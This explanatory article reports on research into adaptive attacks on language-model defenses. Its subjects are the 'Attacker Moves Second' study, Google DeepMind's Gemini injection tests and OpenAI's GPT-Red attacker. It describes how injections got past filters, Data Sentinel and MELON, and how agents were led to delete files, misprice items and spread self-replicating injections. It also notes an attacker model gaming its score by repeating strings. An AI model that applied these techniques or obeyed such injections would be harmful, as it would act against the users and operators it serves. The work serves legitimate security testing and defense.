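GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and his co-authors expected a larger budget to raise these figures but did not test this. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped on that model.

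The third prompting defense, RPO, uses an optimizer to choose text meant to make jailbreaks fail, then adds that text to the prompt. The study attacked it with both GCG and reinforcement learning.

### Training on known attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Circuit Breakers mainly defends against jailbreaks, by disrupting the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The other two train the model to ignore instructions in the data it processes.

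MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Against these defenses, the attacker usually wrote text that imitated instructions from the system's operator.

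The designers generated their training attacks with a mixture of simple rules and optimization. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the image classifiers trained on precomputed or weak attacks. Madry's remedy of searching for attacks throughout training is much harder to apply to text, because no known text attack is as fast and reliable as projected gradient descent is on images.

### Filters that read the text first

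A filter is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell ordinary text from known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public.

The search attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. That is more than many real attackers would see, and it lets the search use blocked attempts to improve later ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

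The injections that got past the filters often looked like routine office correspondence. One was a note about company policy on rescheduled meetings that asked the agent to delete a file. Out of context, the note was not obviously malicious, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop many real messages. PIGuard and Protect AI already blocked so much that the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Some of PIGuard's extra resistance may therefore come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

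With the PIGuard filter in front of MetaSecAlign, a more resistant model, the static attack never succeeded, but the search attack still succeeded in 64% of cases.

### Secrets the attacker is not supposed to know

The last two defenses test for injected instructions. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material, not the user.

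Data Sentinel's designers went beyond a fixed list of attacks by training the detector in a game against simulated attackers. They reported that it caught almost every attack, including those made with GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it in every case. It learned to write text that redefined the main model's task but still let the detector repeat the key. For instance, a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message checked it for spam instead. It did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

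The attacker's first attempts against Data Sentinel were simple, and all of them failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and then quickly improved them. A tester who had stopped before that point would have concluded that the defense was strong.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases even when the attacker did not know how the defense worked, because it happened to find text that triggered the action in the real run but not in the summary run. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon produced a malicious instruction that was conditional on the task, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, and that protection would last only until the attacker read the paper. Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on this kind of secrecy.

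### People against the automated search

More than 500 people entered the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges. Each challenge paired an office task with an injected one. Competitors typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know whether the agent had a defense, or which one. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so competitors had a reason to keep improving an attack after it worked.

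They beat every challenge, though in some only a tiny share of submissions succeeded. With Protect AI in front of GPT-5, the success rate rounds to 0.0%, but at least one submission succeeded.

Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defenses, because competitors differed widely in skill, some submitted the same kind of attack many times, and a few strong or persistent people could change the rate. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, but PromptGuard probably didn't make attacks easier.

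The human attackers and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares a crowd, often of several hundred people, with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Results also varied a lot between runs of the search, so several runs would probably have narrowed the gap. The search missed weaknesses that people could find, but these results don't show that a typical human attacker is better.

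### When the attacker games the score

An automated attacker optimizes whatever its score rewards. In one StruQ experiment, the attacker could choose both the phrase it wanted the model to produce and the text around it, and its score rose as the phrase became more likely. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so the attacker learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about StruQ.

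This kind of error makes a defense look weaker than it is, while most other errors in this field make it look stronger. It matters most when a model judges success. The attacker used against Circuit Breakers trained partly on verdicts from HarmBench's classifier, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such classifiers can be fooled. The 100% result there therefore deserves more caution than the AgentDojo results, where an attack counted as successful if the agent took a particular action. AgentDojo's checks also failed sometimes, and human judges had to settle appeals during the competition.

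### What Nasr did

The study had fourteen authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. According to its contributions statement, Nasr and Carlini proposed using reinforcement learning to break these defenses and worked on the first version. Three Google DeepMind co-authors, Jamie Hayes, Chawin Sitawarin and Juliette Pluto, had independently suggested something similar. Nasr then developed the reinforcement-learning attack, ran its experiments, organized the project, and wrote the first draft with Carlini and Tramèr.

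The results for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, along with part of the work on RPO, therefore come most directly from Nasr's own experiments. Sitawarin ran the search experiments, and Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of LearnPrompting organized the competition. Those two efforts produced the results for the other eight defenses.

Nasr presented the study at a security conference at Stanford on June 23, 2026. The conference program lists him at Anthropic (Stanford, 2026), but the USENIX listing for the same paper still lists him at OpenAI.

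## The standard of evidence, the objections and its use in practice

For Nasr and colleagues, the point of breaking twelve defenses was to change how people test the next ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* asks for five things:

- The attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power.
- Someone designs the attack for that particular defense. Running a published attack such as GCG unchanged does not count.
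- People attack the defense as well as programs. Companies should tell their human testers about every defense in the system, and academics should spend some time trying to break their own.
- Someone reads the successful attacks instead of trusting an automated grader's score.
- Designers release their code, with an easy way for outsiders to attack the defended system.

The study itself fell short on the third, because its competitors did not know which defense they faced.

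One successful adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim that a defense stops such attacks, but failed attacks can't establish the claim, because a better attack may exist. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and how strongly that failure supports the defense depends on how hard the testers tried. They also warn designers not to treat the study's own attacks as the target, since robustness to those attacks is necessary but not sufficient.

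However, a single successful attack doesn't refute every claim a designer might make. It would disprove the claim that prompt injection no longer works on an agent, but checking the claim that half as many injections get through requires measuring the success rate.

### What attackers can afford

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore not prioritized defenses against sophisticated ones. They asked researchers to build threat models around what attacks cost. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that real attackers seldom have. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You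 Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, added that many attacks are too unlikely, or too easy to prevent by other means, to justify the cost of a robust model, though they also identified cases where one is necessary.

The complaint about gradients hardly applies to the 2025 study, which used a gradient attack on only one of its twelve defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also describes how an attacker can run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

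The objection that these attacks are expensive is harder to dismiss. Nasr and colleagues reply that they are asking whether a defense works, and they leave the cost of breaking it to later research. They accept a defense that relies on the difficulty of computation if breaking it is beyond current technology, as it is for good encryption. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not qualify. This is a sensible definition of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a filter may still want to know how much an attack would cost.

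The study did measure one part of the price. For each AgentDojo case, the automated search could send up to 800 queries to the defended system. The medians below count queries up to the first success:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 58 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 73.5 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 38 | 69% |
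| Protect AI | 30 | 81 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 45 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 76 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 82 | 49% |
| MELON | 20 | 110 | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker needed one more query to get past Spotlighting than with no defense. PIGuard more than tripled the number to 46, which is still very few for a program. The difference could matter inside a larger system. A service that suspended accounts after 20 suspicious requests would stop most of these searches against PIGuard but fewer than half of those against Spotlighting.

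These medians cover only the cases in which the search succeeded, so they understate the protection. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search failed in 53% of cases, so a median over all cases would be above 800. The median over successes alone is 73.5, close to the undefended 58. Leaving out the failures may also explain why Prompt Sandwiching appears to make attacks on GPT-5 Mini faster.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses gave no improvement over an undefended model, which holds for three of the four models they tested. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance over 80 cases. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker with more queries to use against GPT-5 Mini would probably have to start new runs rather than extend existing ones.

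### What "broken" leaves out

A defense that stops nine attackers in ten counts as broken by this standard, but many people would still want it. The human competition gives some idea of how much an imperfect defense helps, because it ran each challenge with and without a defense.

MELON looks useful by that measure. The share of submissions that succeeded fell on five of the six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. At those rates, a competitor would need about 9 tries on average without MELON and 250 with it. With Protect AI, the rate rose on four models and was 0.0% with and without it on the other two. With Spotlighting, the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

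Each defense faced only one pair of tasks, and the mix of competitors could differ between challenges, so most of these changes mean little. Only MELON shows a fairly consistent fall.

Even a real drop of that size protects less than it seems to if attackers can reuse the injections that work. Someone who needs 250 tries to write a working injection can then send it to thousands of people. The per-submission rate measures how hard the first success is, which matters most when each try uses up the attacker's resources or risks discovery.

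Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can be useful as one part of a broader defense, since they are easy to install. PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many real attackers may use nothing stronger.

### Too many possible attacks to search

When an attack alters an image, everyone can agree on whether it stayed within the permitted pixel change. Text attacks have no such limit, since an attacker can put almost anything in an email. If nobody can define the full set of possible attacks, it is hard to know what a failed search for one shows, so the standard might only be able to show that a defense fails, not that it works.

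Nasr and colleagues largely accept this. They compare testing language-model defenses with ordinary computer security rather than image research, because in computer security experts write attacks by hand for one system. They demand human testers for the same reason.

Testers can define the attacker's goal precisely, even if they can't define the attacker's inputs. In a prompt-injection test, software can check whether the agent sent a specific password to a specific address. A jailbreak test usually needs a person or model to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. A failed attack on an agent is therefore easier to interpret than a failed jailbreak, though neither proves that the system is secure.

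### Defenses that plan before they read

The study left out a group of defenses, including CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The system decides from that request alone that the agent will read one email and write a summary. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent does not forward it, because forwarding is not in the plan.

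Nasr and colleagues skipped these defenses because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their test cases. Such a guarantee is better evidence than any search for a successful attack could give. A skeptic could complain that they spared their own work, since five of CaMeL's ten designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, co-wrote the study, but the guarantee is a sound reason for the exclusion. The exclusion does narrow the main result, because the study's agent tests cover defenses that let a model read untrusted text and then decide what to do. They are no evidence against a design that takes this decision away from that model.

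According to Nasr and colleagues, defenses that require an agent to plan ahead suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can do. An agent can't plan ahead for "do whatever is on the to-do list in this document", because the steps depend on what the document contains. For a fair test, they suggest choosing tasks where the plan has to depend partly on the data, because an attacker could then influence the plan.

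### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Five months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, Google DeepMind published an account of its own adaptive testing, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes a set of automated attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Nasr was one of its fourteen authors, and several of the others also worked on the later study.

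In a typical test, a simulated user mentions a passport number and later asks Gemini to summarize an email that contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email-sending function with the attacker's address and the right passport number. The attacker knows neither the number nor the earlier conversation, so the same email has to work on many users. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the search could produce a new injection for each AgentDojo case.

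The automated attackers refine their text on one set of conversations, and the testers then try it on 500 others. In one method, a model proposes attacks and a second model criticizes them, guided by the target's probability of complying. Another method adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. A third uses only Gemini's output, which normally shows only whether the attack worked. To recognize near misses, Shi and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn the output into the function call the attacker wanted.

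Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defenses, at least one of these methods succeeded on more than 70% of the test conversations in every setting. The tests left out safeguards that the public product had and assumed no rate limits or monitoring, so they measure the model's weakness rather than the risk to a typical user.

Shi and colleagues found that many defenses that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed when those attacks changed slightly. They also found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A fourth method rewrote successful attacks for new situations to produce thousands of varied examples, which Google DeepMind used to train Gemini 2.5. This training made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. Shi and colleagues still decline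 to call any model truly robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks, and they recommend protection at every layer of the system.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

After OpenAI's internal automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections, the company updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. Nasr and seventeen others wrote the paper on it, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

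GPT-Red learned by playing against defender models that were learning at the same time. A round works as follows:

1. The system picks a defender, an ordinary task such as searching the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing a password.
2. GPT-Red gets control of one item the defender will read, such as a single search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
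3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so refusing to do anything does not pay.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one early run against nine models, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

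OpenAI trained GPT-Red from a copy of GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. One of GPT-Red's precursors discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

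OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. People had done better in the 2025 study, but that comparison counted a whole crowd as successful if any one member succeeded. Practice on the target also explains part of the new gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

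GPT-Red's attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office bears on the objection about attackers' limited access. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation, then used what it had learned on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can build a good enough copy of a system may need very few queries to the real one.

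### Does GPT-5.6 meet the 2025 standard?

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. Direct injections arrive in a message to the model, not in a web page or file it reads.

That figure is weak evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. Madry's image classifiers were also trained against the attack used to test them, but other researchers' attacks later failed to push their accuracy below the claimed level. The GPT-Red test is much better than a static one because GPT-Red can revise its text while attacking GPT-5.6, but it learned to attack on models only up to GPT-5.5. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would come closer to the 2025 standard.

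The 0.05% is also an average over attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Wallace and colleagues ran several tests on material that GPT-5.6 had not seen in training, and it did worse on them. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Errors in the test data and grading account for some of the failures. Even so, its failure rate in its best category was 11%, far above 0.05%.

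GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 live in the scenarios from the public competition, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is probably the most informative result, since the attacker could adapt and the scenarios were new to both models. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so those products should be harder to break. But at a 4% success rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success.

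GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, once the testers had corrected one grading error. By the 2025 standard, this result is among the weakest as evidence, because people wrote the attacks for earlier models and replaying them is a static test. A new competition would be needed to show how GPT-5.6 copes with people who can study it and adapt.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had gone on to find prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write or send anything.
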